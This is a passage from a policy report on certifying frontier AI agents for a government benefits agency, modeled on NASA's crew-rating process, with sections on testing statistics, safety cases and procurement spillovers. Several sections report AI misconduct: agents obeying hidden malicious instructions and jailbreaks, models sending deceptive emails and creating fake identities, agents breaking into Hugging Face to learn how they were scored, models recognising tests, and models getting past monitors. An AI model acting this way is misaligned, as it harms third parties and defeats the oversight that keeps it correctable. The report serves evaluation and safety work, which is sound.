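NASA certifies a particular spacecraft for a particular mission, and its officials accept the remaining risks. The NSA's director does neither for a covered model, but buyers may wrongly treat the process as a certificate. Tillipman expects participation to work as a credential because a purchasing official can point to it if something goes wrong. Smaller developers told Nolan that customers may see the closed models as "government-approved".

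### What present tests measure

Most evaluations of frontier models cover one of four subjects:

| Subject | A typical test | Use to the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Give the model software with known flaws and count how many it can exploit | Shows what attackers might do with the model |
| Biology and chemistry | Compare what people achieve with the model's help and without it | Little |
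| Honesty | Find out what the model believes, then give it a reason to say something else | Shows whether it might mislead a caseworker |
| Conduct as an agent | Give the model tools and a task, and watch whether it stays within its instructions | Shows whether it obeys instructions hidden in documents |

Governments have put most of their effort into the first two subjects because these concern national security. Civilian buyers usually care more about the other two.

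*Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), which CAISI published before the halt, shows how useful CAISI's results can be. It compares three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. When the models worked as agents in a simulated environment and came across malicious instructions, the most secure DeepSeek model was about 12 times as likely to follow them as the American frontier models. When testers made plainly malicious requests using a common method of getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of them and the American models with 8%. An American government office is hardly a neutral judge of a Chinese rival, but bias in the choice of tests is unlikely to explain such large gaps. All seven models are now out of date, so an agency would need new results.

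In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with internet access and with important safety filters switched off. According to Nolan, the models unexpectedly took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, including sending deceptive emails and creating fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute said that the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviors, so they are weak evidence that one model is worse than the other. It did not fully understand why the models had targeted real people and organizations.

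An agency normally buys a model with its filters on, and those filters might have blocked some of these actions. But the test showed how the models may behave if the filters fail.

### Why a good result may not last

A model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 conversations and agent records, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for humans and 50% for guessing. A model has to recognize a test to cheat on it, though recognizing one does not prove that it will cheat. The benefits agency can make recognition harder by mixing its doctored files with ordinary ones from its archive.

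Some models also try to find out how testers will score them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. If a model works toward the score instead of the task, a high score is poor evidence that it will do the task well for a customer.

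Results also depend on how hard the testers try. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), the US AI Safety Institute described tests of an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best standard attack made the agent follow a malicious instruction 11% of the time. Experts then wrote new attacks for that model, and the best of these worked 81% of the time. Trying each attack 25 times also raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

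This is a serious problem for the benefits agency's own test. If its staff copy well-known hidden instructions from the internet, the assistant may obey 4 in 1,000, while a skilled fraudster who submits claim after claim succeeds far more often. The agency's result is a fair estimate of the success rate for attacks like the ones in its files, but closer to a minimum for a determined attacker.

The tools and settings around a model also affect test results, so an agency should use its contractual right to test the system it will receive, even if someone has already tested the underlying model.

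Testers may soon have less evidence of why a model did something. They often get this evidence from its visible reasoning, the working it writes out before it answers. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and can better control what their written reasoning shows when asked to. In simulated tests, recent models were also more likely than older ones to get past a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute says no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning. A buyer should therefore be cautious about relying on an old certificate for a new model, even if the new model gets the same score, because the testers may have understood less about how it got that score.

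### Should accredited outsiders do the testing?

Government offices have tested many AI models, but CAISI no longer publishes its findings, so an American buyer can see few results that a developer did not pay for or select. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes too far in arguing that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by the developers or by assessors they choose.

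Under Tillipman's proposal, CAISI would publish a common testing method and accredit private assessors, who would test models in secure facilities. The NSA would contribute its knowledge of threats in a confidential annex. A buyer could then understand what a result means without seeing the test questions, and no single office would have early access to every powerful model. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the proposed FRONTIER Act, also wants a civilian agency in charge, so that people outside the government can question its decisions.

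Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside the agency to catch errors. It proposes having research centers that the government already funds, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, assess the models. Government officials would still make the final decision, as they do for cloud services under FedRAMP.

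The most obvious objection to outside assessments is that they take time and money, and the Pentagon's cybersecurity program shows what happens when there are too few assessors. Liu replies that the research centers already have secure buildings, technical staff and government contracts. That would help with the handful of models the NSA might designate, but much less if every agency wanted its own test of every new version.

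Secrecy is harder to deal with. If a test leaks, developers can train their models to pass it, and each additional assessor is another place where somebody could steal an unreleased model. Assessors can also make dangerous mistakes. Nolan describes a case in which the outside company Irregular misconfigured a cybersecurity test, and a Meta model got onto the internet and broke into another company's systems. The British government's own testers also failed to keep their models away from real targets, so the Irregular case is not a strong reason to prefer government staff. Any tester, public or private, should have to show that it can contain a model before it receives one.

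Assessors may also start to serve the organizations they depend on, a risk known as capture. A private assessor that developers choose and pay has a reason to be lenient, because a strict one may lose customers. The federally funded centers avoid this because their agreements limit outside work and they take no money from the developers. But several depend on the Pentagon, whose leaders want new models in use within 30 days of release. The NSA has a similar conflict of interest because it is already using Mythos to test military networks and look for weaknesses in foreign ones, according to *New York Times* reporting cited by Defense One.

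An accreditation body could reduce both kinds of pressure by assigning assessors itself and paying them from a fund that developers and agencies both contribute to. It would also need the power to publish a bad result when neither the developer nor the agency wants it known.

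## What would a NASA-style certification of an AI model contain?

A certificate modeled on NASA's would cover one use of a model, list what could go wrong, and set limits on failure. An official who accepts the remaining risk would sign it. The benefits agency from earlier sections illustrates how much of this is possible today. Suppose it wants to replace its letter-drafting assistant with an agent that reads a claim, compares it with wage records, asks the claimant for missing documents, and approves simple payments of up to $2,000. The agent sends every refusal and every larger payment to a caseworker with its recommendation. The agency receives 100,000 claims a year.

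The Department of Veterans Affairs uses AI in claims processing, and its officials say the technology won't replace the people who do this work. Representative Nikki Budzinski said some employees report that it produces incorrect information (Robles, 2026, *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*).

NASA's rules for crewed missions beyond low Earth orbit are a good template because they set out the whole procedure in one place. *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024) lists 23 products that a program must supply, from a description of the system to a plan for keeping it in its certified condition. The table reduces them to eight items.

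| Item | For the claims agent | Status in late 2026 | Who offers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference mission | One benefit, one model version, a fixed set of tools, trained caseworkers | Available now | The agency can write it alone |
| Hazard list | Wrong refusals, fraud, leaked files, inattentive caseworkers | Partly available | Developers' system cards cover general risks; OMB's impact assessment covers harm to the public |
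| Requirements | A maximum failure rate for each hazard | Missing | No standard exists, so the agency must choose its own limits |
| Evidence | Tests on claim files, expert attacks, a trial alongside caseworkers | Partly available | System cards, developers' safety cases, the agency's own tests |
| Waivers | A written reason for each unmet requirement | Available now | OMB's rules for high-impact AI |
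| Named risk acceptor | A signature from an accountable official | Available now | OMB's rules for high-impact AI |
| Readiness review | A check before launch and at fixed intervals afterward | Partly available | OMB's independent review, but only of the impact assessment |
| Recertification | A list of changes that void the certificate | Partly available | Change notices and trial periods under GSA's clause |

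### The mission and its hazards

The agency would begin by describing the reference mission: the benefit, the languages and documents the agent accepts, the databases it can read and the payments it can make. NASA certifies a spacecraft together with its rocket and ground systems, so the agency would also name the exact model version, the filters and instructions around it, and the training its caseworkers need. If the agency excluded claims involving suspected identity theft, ordinary software would have to send those claims to a caseworker before the agent read them.

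Testers can also use a precise mission to choose their test files. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes a way to model the conditions in which a system will operate and draw test cases from them at random. If 8% of claimants upload a photograph of a crumpled pay slip, about 8% of the test files should contain one. But people have to work out the right answer for each file, which takes a lot of time.

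The hazard list comes next. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) applies standard safety engineering to frontier AI and distinguishes a hazard, a potential source of harm, from a hazardous event, which can cause the harm. A hidden instruction in a claim file is a hazard, and the agent obeying it is a hazardous event. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be.

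Developers' published documents help with only part of this list. Their system cards, the reports that accompany new models, describe the model's risks and safeguards in general. Their safety frameworks mostly concern catastrophes, and one influential proposal for AI safety cases covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The harm to a family that loses its rent money because an agent misread a pay slip is far below that threshold, so the agency has to add this hazard itself.

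The first rows of its list might look like this, with limits invented for the example:

| What could go wrong | Possible cause | Control | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent recommends refusing an eligible person | Misread document, outdated rule | A caseworker decides; quick appeals | 1 in 270 claims |
| The agent pays a fraudster | Hidden instruction | Ordinary code blocks payments to unverified accounts | 1 in a million claims |
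| Caseworkers accept bad recommendations | Habit, time pressure | Supervisors plant errors to test attention | Staff catch 9 of 10 planted errors |

The last row follows NASA's practice of analyzing human error in every phase of a mission. At 100,000 claims a year, the first limit allows about 370 wrong recommendations. If caseworkers catch nine in ten of them, 37 eligible people still lose their benefits until they appeal.

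Nobody has set standard limits like these for AI. Feakins and colleagues consider this one of the biggest obstacles, because in older industries engineers derive a system's safety requirements from established regulations and standards. Frontier developers have their own graded levels, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, but these specify safeguards for models with dangerous capabilities, not how often a model may make a mistake. The agency could instead start from the error rate of its own caseworkers, much as NASA compared its first limits with the Shuttle's record, though it may have to measure that rate first.

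### Safety cases

NASA's certification package collects evidence from many sources. For AI, the nearest equivalent is a safety case, which Feakins and colleagues define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that some regulatory frameworks, such as the European Commission's, also require companies to explain in their model reports why they decided to deploy.

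A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. For example, the agency might claim that hidden instructions will lead to a fraudulent payment in fewer than one in a million payment claims. It could argue that the agent rarely obeys such instructions, and that when it does, ordinary code stops money from going to an unverified account. The evidence would come from testing the agent and inspecting the code.

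The argument matters because a test result does not support a claim by itself. For example, "The agent obeyed 4 of 1,000 hidden instructions" supports the claim only if the test files resemble what fraudsters will send. Feakins and colleagues criticize one published AI safety case for attaching evidence to a claim without an argument connecting them.

They also object that most AI safety cases begin too late. Developers finish a model, test it for dangerous behavior, and use the results to argue that they can release it. Aircraft makers also test their planes, but they justify safety mainly by the engineering decisions they made during design. An AI safety case should likewise cover the choice of training data and training methods, and it should continue until the developer retires the model. An agency cannot write those parts itself, but it can write the case for its own use of the model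 and ask the developer for the rest.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects that safety cases have bad effects on how developers reason, and would prefer that they focus on collecting evidence. Safety engineers have a similar worry about "paper safety," in which a team decides to go ahead and then writes a document to justify the decision. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case develops out of risk management throughout a project. That is true, but a vendor that wants to sell an agent has a strong incentive to write a case that justifies a decision it has already made, so the agency would need its own reviewer to look for flaws in the argument.

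Developers' evidence also has gaps. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reviewed nine public documents from frontier developers and found only one result reported with the exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the documents reported how strongly the trials depended on one another, though this dependence can greatly change what a result means.

### Waivers, signatures and readiness

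Federal rules already provide much of the procedure for accepting risk. OMB's high-impact category covers systems that affect benefits eligibility, according to PolicyRisk, so the agency must test the agent before deployment and complete an impact assessment. Someone at the agency who did not help develop the agent must review the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it. The agency still needs a separate authorization to operate (ATO).

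The agency's chief AI officer can waive an OMB requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. The officer must confirm each year that the waiver is still valid, and the agency normally has to publish a summary. These waivers cover only OMB's procedures, such as testing and human oversight, so an agency that sets its own limit of 1 in 270 must also decide who can approve an AI agent that exceeds it.

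NASA makes it much harder than OMB does for one person to accept a risk. According to Bayt, a waiver of a technical requirement for a deep-space mission needs agreement from the chief engineer, the chief medical officer, the head of safety, the director of the Johnson Space Center and the official accountable for the risk. OMB wants officials "at the lowest appropriate level" to accept risks from AI, and its independent reviewer can raise concerns but not block the decision. A manager who works closely with claims will understand the agent better than the head of the agency does, but may find it hard to tell the head of the agency that the launch has to wait.

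OMB also exempts small, short pilots from its minimum practices, although agencies must still apply them where practicable. In a pilot with real claimants, as in Starliner's crewed test flight, people depend on the system before anyone has certified it. A safer pilot would let the agent process copies of real claims while caseworkers decide the originals without seeing its output.

NASA reviews readiness before each flight. Because an AI agent may work every day, the agency buying it could hold a review before deployment and then every month. At each review, the agency would check that the certified version is running, that the claims still match the reference mission, and that staff have investigated recent failures.

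The agency should also define what counts as a serious incident before one happens. NASA took 21 months to classify Starliner's crewed test as a serious mishap, partly because its reporting requirements were ambiguous, according to *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, the NASA inspector general's summary of its 2026 audit.

### How many trials would it take?

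Suppose the agent handles *n* test claims without a single failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below some limit, the agency needs enough trials that an agent at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

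For a limit of 1 in 270, this gives 808 trials.

| Limit on the failure rate | Failure-free trials needed | Failures a year at the limit, with 100,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 270 | 808 | 370 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 100 |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | 0.1 |

The agency could manage 808 trials, but if the agent fails once, the agency needs about 1,280 trials to support the same conclusion. A good agent can also fail the test by bad luck. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 540, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 808 trials without a failure. The agency should therefore choose a larger test that allows a few failures, to limit the chance of rejecting a good agent as well as that of accepting a bad one.

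If a caseworker took five minutes to check each result, three million trials would take 250,000 hours to check, or about 125 years of full-time work. The agency could have another AI model score the results instead. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) proposes a method for this. People label a small sample to estimate how often the AI judge is wrong, and the testers then adjust the passing score to allow for those errors and for the uncertainty of the estimate. This would be very difficult for a failure rate of one in a million, because even a judge that wrongly reported one failure in 1,000 trials would raise about 3,000 false alarms.

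Similar test files make all these numbers too optimistic. Suppose the agency writes 40 hidden instructions and puts each into 25 claim files. If the agent ignores an instruction in one file, it will probably ignore it in the others, so the 1,000 files contain less information than 1,000 independent ones. Kaur uses a standard correction:

effective trials = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*],

where *m* is the number of files in each group and *ρ* measures how alike the results within a group are. With *m* = 25 and a modest *ρ* of 0.1, the 1,000 files are worth about 294. The agency would need roughly 2,750 such files to match 808 independent trials.

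Kaur argues against dismissing safety tests altogether. Finding no failures in a few hundred varied prompts is good evidence that a failure is rarer than 1 in 100. Most of the eight public test sets Kaur examined are large enough for that, but even the largest, with 2,100 items, is too small to show that a failure is rarer than 1 in 1,000.

### Why a few flights were enough for NASA

Crew Dragon flew to the space station only twice before NASA certified it. Two successes are statistically compatible even with a capsule that fails three times out of four. NASA could certify it because most of the evidence came from sources other than those flights.

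Engineers can calculate how a spacecraft will behave from physics and from measurements of its parts. They know how heat moves through a shield and how much pressure a tank can hold, and they have failure records for similar valves. According to Bayt, flight tests are meant to show that the whole system works together and to "validate the analytical models that are the foundation of all other analyses". One flight can therefore support conclusions about many possible flights. If a heat shield reaches the predicted temperature on a gentle return, engineers have more reason to trust their prediction for a steeper one that nobody has flown.

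Physical models can also be wrong or incomplete, as Starliner's thrusters showed. But when a thruster overheats, engineers can look for the cause, correct the model and repeat the calculation.

Nobody has a comparable model for a frontier AI system. Developers know exactly how the system computes each word, but they cannot work out from its weights how often it will misread a pay slip, or assume that two claims that look alike to a person will produce similar answers. Each test mostly provides evidence about similar inputs, so the agency has to rely much more on the number of trials. Research on how AI systems work internally might eventually help, and Feakins and colleagues discuss it as a possible source of evidence for safety cases.

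Until then, the agency can rely less on the model. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that certifying a program at one failure in a billion by sampling alone would take about three billion failure-free runs. If testers can prove that the program works on most inputs, they only need to sample from the rest.

The claims agent could benefit from this idea even though nobody can prove much about the model inside it. Suppose 99% of claimants already have a verified bank account on file, and ordinary code prevents the agent from changing it. The agent can then send money to the wrong account only in the remaining 1% of claims. To keep such payments below one in a million claims, it must fail in fewer than one in 10,000 of the claims with new accounts. Showing this takes about 30,000 failure-free trials instead of 3 million. This reduction depends on new accounts staying at 1%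 of claims, and fraudsters would have a reason to submit claims with new accounts.

### Fraudsters and models that recognize tests

Random trials measure the average failure rate over the files in the test, but a fraudster doesn't send average files. A certain phrase might make the agent approve a false claim 90% of the time but appear in only one in ten million ordinary files. A random test of three million files would probably not include it. A fraudster who discovers the phrase and puts it into 500 claims of $2,000 each could collect about $900,000.

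This risk is realistic, as Chad Bungard of the Social Security Administration's inspector general's office said that criminals are looking to AI to commit fraud (Graham, 2026, *AI 'is changing the game' in fraud threats and prevention efforts*). Kaur shows that a test that finds no failures doesn't set an upper limit on failures in real use unless the testers can justify an assumption connecting test inputs to real ones. Kaur also knows of no large public collection of real attacks that testers could draw from.

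Expert attackers can provide better evidence. Suppose a team can break 90% of weak agents but only 10% of strong ones. If it fails to break the agency's agent, the odds that the agent is strong rise ninefold. But if the team can also break 85% of strong agents, its failure multiplies the odds by only 1.5. These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements. To estimate what share of weak agents it can break, the team would have to practice on agents known to be weak, and developers rarely report such practice.

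A campaign in which an expert makes 100 attempts and learns from each one counts as a single trial, because the attempts are not independent. To get a second trial, the agency needs another team that starts from the beginning. This is expensive, but a few good campaigns can reveal more about fraud than thousands of random files.

If a model recognizes tests and behaves better in them, more trials do not help, because they all have the same flaw. Testing the agent on copies of real claims reduces this problem, since they are the files it would see in service. The agency can also keep checking after launch. If caseworkers recheck 60 randomly chosen claims a week and find no failures in a year, the agency can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below about 1 in 1,000. However, it can combine a year of checks only if the agent does not change during that time.

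### Where the comparison with spacecraft breaks down

Vendors update models much more often than companies redesign capsules. When a design changes, NASA does a "delta" certification, which covers only the parts of the system that the change affects. Spacecraft engineers can usually trace those effects, but retraining a model may change almost any of its behaviors, including some that nobody meant to alter. The buying agency should therefore repeat all its tests after a model is retrained, though the reference mission, the hazard list and the limits can stay the same.

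Repeating a test of a model is far cheaper than repeating a flight. Once the agency has 3,000 files with known answers, it could probably test a new version on them overnight. Its operating experience would be harder to replace. With monthly updates, 60 checks a week provide only about 260 for each version, enough to show a failure rate below about 1 in 87. The agency could ask the vendor to keep one version available for a year, but it would miss improvements, including better resistance to attacks.

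Certifying a specific use also avoids the impossible task of testing every use of a general model. The certificate for the claims agent does not cover medical advice from the same model, just as a certificate for station flights does not cover a trip to the Moon. The agency must then keep the agent within its certified use. If a busy office tested the agent only on unemployment claims and then began sending it disability claims, the agent would be working outside its tested limits, as Starliner's thrusters did.

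Agencies would repeat a lot of work if each certified every use separately. Bayt allows a program manager to seek separate certification for part of a system, for example when it has a recurring role in missions. By analogy, a central office could assess the model once for hazards that many uses share, such as obedience to hidden instructions. Each agency would then test its own tools, files and staff.

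Unlike claimants, astronauts know about the dangers, help review the vehicle and work for the agency that accepts the risk. An agency that wrongly refuses claims may save money. A capsule also carries only a few people at a time, while an error in a model can repeat across thousands of claims, as errors did in Michigan's fraud-detection system.

Unlike a death in orbit, a wrong refusal can often be corrected. OMB requires agencies to offer people a timely human review and, where appropriate, a chance to appeal. The agency could therefore reasonably accept a higher failure rate than NASA, but only if its appeals are fast enough to prevent an eviction. It could also give an advocate for claimants the role that astronauts' representatives have at NASA, with access to the evidence and the right to record a dissent.

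Finally, NASA paid for much of the development of its commercial capsules, while the benefits agency is buying a model that already exists. NASA allowed for existing spacecraft in 2010 by agreeing to consider their flight history. The benefits agency could likewise give credit for a year of reliable service at another agency that handles similar claims. It would need that agency's failure records, not just a recommendation, and would have to check that the model and tools were the same. It would still have less influence over the design than NASA had.

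### What would make the signature meaningful?

Starliner shows that a buyer can have a detailed procedure and still lack the knowledge to use it. According to NASA OIG, NASA had limited contractual rights to Boeing's flight-simulator training data but did not use them, so it never fully analyzed the simulation failures. The auditors attributed NASA's overconfidence in Boeing to the company's long experience, and warned that staff shortages could continue to impede NASA's oversight.

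An agency could easily make the same mistakes with a famous AI developer, for instance by never using its right to test under GSA's clause. After the software errors on Starliner's 2019 flight, NASA planned much closer supervision of Boeing's software. Most of those steps have an equivalent for the claims agent:

| NASA's plan for Starliner's software | Equivalent for the claims agent |
|---|---|
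| Place NASA staff with Boeing's software team | Regular meetings with the people who test the model, including about failed tests |
| Give more support to the board that controls software changes | See proposed model changes early enough to test them and object |
| Audit the scripts that Boeing uses in tests | Read the vendor's test files, scoring rules and full logs |
| Improve independent verification | Run secret tests on the exact system that caseworkers will use |
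| Reopen hazard reports where necessary | Revise the hazard list after every serious failure |

The agency could do the last two with little help from the vendor. It would have to negotiate most of the others, because notices under GSA's clause can arrive too late for the agency to object. Smaller agencies may have to share access through a central office, because a developer is unlikely to hold regular meetings with hundreds of customers.

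The agency would need a statistician or evaluation engineer, a security specialist who can attack AI agents, and experienced caseworkers who know the right answer to a difficult claim. It would also need someone to maintain the hazard list and follow up every incident. Contractors could do some of this work, but the agency needs enough expertise of its own to recognize a poor test. It can check this by having its staff repeat one of the vendor's tests and explain any difference in the results. If they cannot, the official who signs is mostly relying on the vendor's word.

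The official must also be able to refuse to sign, as NASA could in 2024 because it had another spacecraft for Starliner's crew. The benefits agency needs enough trained caseworkers to process claims without the agent for as long as a repair takes. If it has dismissed them to pay for the agent, the official will be under heavy pressure to sign regardless of the test results.

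## Do government purchasing terms change what everyone else gets?

The benefits agency's certificate covers one use of one model. A private insurer may use the same model to read its own customers' claims, and fraudsters can hide instructions in those claims too. If the agency persuades the vendor to make the model better at ignoring such instructions, the insurer may benefit without asking. But the vendor may improve only the version it sells to the agency.

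### How a term spreads

A government purchasing term often reaches other customers because one product is cheaper to maintain than two. Suppose a developer earns $100 million a year from the government and $50 billion from everyone else. The government demands a change that costs $20 million to make, and a separate government version would cost another $40 million a year to run. The table compares the developer's options in the first year, using invented costs and counting lost sales as a cost.

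| Effect on other customers | Change the model for everyone | Make a separate version | Stop selling to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't mind the change | **$20 million** | $60 million | $100 million |
| They spend 0.1% less | $70 million | **$60 million** | $100 million |
| They spend 0.3% less, and a separate version needs its own $500 million training run | $170 million | $560 million | **$100 million** |

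In this example, losing one thousandth of its other sales costs the developer half as much as losing the government as a customer. A term is therefore most likely to reach everyone if other customers want it or don't notice it. The insurer would welcome a model that ignores hidden instructions, but might object to one that refuses more of its legitimate requests.

Flowdown clauses can bind companies that have no contract with the government. According to Tillipman, the Energy Department's clause on "Unbiased AI Principles" applies to subcontractors at every tier. A consulting firm with one federal client might also require incident reporting in its agreement with a model's developer, then use the same agreement when it serves private clients.

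Other buyers may copy what the government asks for, especially if they cannot judge a model themselves. President Trump's June 2026 executive order could encourage this. It directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to help states, local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate".

Finally, Congress or a regulator can turn a purchasing term into a rule for the whole market. By then companies have experience with the term, and those that already comply have less reason to oppose it.

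### Three pathways to a requirement

Tillipman describes three ways the government could make its frontier-model tests a condition of doing business with it. They differ in how much legal authority they need and how easily outsiders can see them.

Congress can pass a statute about what agencies buy. A statute is the most visible route and the hardest to reverse, but none supports the frontier-model framework.

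The president can instead issue an executive order, which the White House budget office and the purchasing agencies turn into memos, regulations and clauses. GSA's AI clause came about this way. The public can usually read the result, and companies may get a chance to comment.

Ordinary contract practice is the least visible pathway. An agency can give bidders extra credit for taking part in the government's tests. A contracting officer can also consider participation when deciding whether a company is responsible enough to receive a contract, and a main contractor can require it of a supplier. None of this has to appear in a published rule, so a developer that loses a bid may never know how much its refusal to take part mattered.

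### Accessibility, cars and cloud services

Tillipman models the statutory route on Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires federal agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors had to document how well their products complied, and other public bodies and large companies began asking for the same documents. Tillipman argues that vendors found it cheaper to build accessibility into their main products than to maintain separate versions for federal buyers.

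This account of the mechanism is plausible, but it doesn't include an estimate of the effect. Other disability laws and lawsuits pushed companies in the same direction, so Section 508 probably accounts for only part of the change. Accessibility features rarely make a product worse for other users, so they belong in the first row of the table.

Car safety is an older example. In 1964 Congress told GSA to set safety standards for the cars that federal agencies bought. Two years later it passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which covered all new cars and told regulators to base their first standards on existing ones. Those standards drew heavily on GSA's. Public anger about road deaths was also growing, so the purchasing rules probably did more to give regulators a starting text than to prompt Congress to act.

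FedRAMP, the security program for cloud services, began as guidance from the White House budget office. It soon became a practical requirement for selling cloud services to agencies, and Congress later wrote it into law. This supports Tillipman's point that a federal preference can become a requirement. It is weaker evidence that private customers got safer services, because a vendor can meet the government's conditions in a separate environment, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT Mil.

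CSET claims more broadly that the government's position as a major customer turned NIST's cybersecurity framework into the "de facto standard" for governments and industries worldwide. CSET's source is NIST's own summary of comments it had requested. People who answer such a request are more likely than others to use the framework, and some companies may have adopted it because it was useful and free.

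Hardening can also be reversed. Tillipman's other example was CMMC, the Pentagon's cybersecurity program for contractors. The Pentagon suspended the program's outside assessments less than three weeks after her article appeared in June 2026.

### Green buildings in California

The best measurements of spillover come from construction. Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, studied California cities that required their own new buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually LEED (Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design). LEED awards points for features such as energy efficiency. These policies applied only to government buildings, so any effect on private developers was a spillover.

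Cities that adopt such policies tend to be richer and greener, so private developers there might have built greener buildings anyway. Simcoe and Toffel therefore compared 26 adopting cities with 180 others of similar size and with a similar share of Toyota Priuses, which they used as a sign of environmental enthusiasm. The matched groups were also alike in income, education and other measures.

Private developers in the adopting cities registered about 2.1 more buildings for LEED certification for each year the policy was in place. Simcoe and Toffel describe this as a 30% increase over the average of 7.4, but 7.4 is the average city's total for 2001 to 2008. A city three years into its policy would be about six buildings ahead, so the cumulative effect could be much larger than 30%. This may be why NBER's *Public Procurement and the Private Supply of Green Buildings* (2013), a summary of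 an earlier version of their paper, reports that the standard spread nearly twice as fast in adopting cities.

Cities that bordered an adopting city also had about 12% more private registrations. These neighbors had no such policy, so it is less likely that the effect came from officials giving green projects faster permits.

The evidence is weaker when each city is compared with its own past. Private registrations grew faster after the policy began in both adopting and neighboring cities, but the difference was statistically significant only among the neighbors, which were a larger group.

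Simcoe and Toffel's explanation for the effect is that developers and their suppliers had been waiting for each other. Developers were reluctant to plan a LEED building without architects and contractors who knew the standard, while those professionals were reluctant to study for the exam without clients. A city's policy guaranteed the professionals some work. Adopting cities gained about nine more accredited professionals a year than similar cities, though this estimate is less certain. The effect on developers was no stronger in cities with more environmentally minded residents, which suggests the policies did not work mainly by making people aware of LEED.

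AI testing has a similar standoff, because few people can evaluate a frontier model and few will train for the work until someone pays for it regularly. If agencies bought many independent tests, assessors could learn on government work and then test models for hospitals and insurers. The most likely benefit to private buyers may therefore be a supply of competent assessors, even if the government's purchasing terms never change a model.

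Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their results where the government buys a small share of the market or where builders gain little from complying. In their study, governments accounted for 26% of US spending on maintenance and repair construction, and other research had found that LEED buildings earned 3% to 5% more rent. They also note that a sharp cutoff can backfire, because some suppliers that would otherwise have done better may aim just above it. If the benefits agency accepts any assistant that obeys at most five of 1,000 hidden instructions, a vendor that has reached four may stop improving. Giving extra credit for better results would reduce this problem.

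### Private passengers on a NASA-certified capsule

NASA's certificate for Crew Dragon covers only missions with NASA or NASA-sponsored crew, but SpaceX also sells flights to private customers. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025) explains that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses these launches mainly to protect the public on the ground. Congress has largely barred the agency from regulating the safety of the people on board until January 2028. This "learning period" was due to end in 2012, but Congress has extended it several times.

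Companies must instead tell passengers in writing about the risks and the vehicle's safety record, and must say that the US government has not certified it. A private passenger on Crew Dragon therefore receives this warning even though NASA has certified the design for its own astronauts.

That passenger still gets much of what NASA paid for. The escape system, the backup computers and the valves that SpaceX replaced after the 2019 explosion are part of the capsule, and SpaceX has little reason to remove them for private flights. The one-product mechanism is strongest here because building a second, less safe capsule would cost SpaceX money and frighten its customers.

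NASA's readiness reviews do not carry over to private missions in the same way. A private crew may fly a different kind of mission from the one NASA certified, and NASA does not have to judge whether that mission is safe. Similarly, the insurer in the earlier example may get the same model as the benefits agency without the agency's payment controls or trained caseworkers.

So far, NASA's requirements have spread mainly through the vehicles it pays to use, and they have not become the industry standard. As of May 2025, Blue Origin and Virgin Galactic were flying private passengers on short suborbital trips, which NASA's station requirements do not cover. An industry advisory committee described companies' use of published safety standards as "minimal", according to the Congressional Research Service. NASA's influence may grow if it buys time on private space stations as planned, since their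 owners would have to meet its requirements.

They have not become law either, more than two decades after Congress created the learning period. A SpaceX executive argued that early rules could freeze designs before companies had found better ones. The FAA answered that the absence of rules might have slowed the development of industry standards, and a RAND Corporation study ordered by Congress did not find that the moratorium had helped to develop them. The safety record is still too short to settle the argument. By May 2025 nobody had died on a commercial orbital flight, but there had been only about 15 flights. Even a vehicle with a 1-in-10 chance of disaster on each flight would have about a 20% chance of completing that many without one.

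### Separate models for the government

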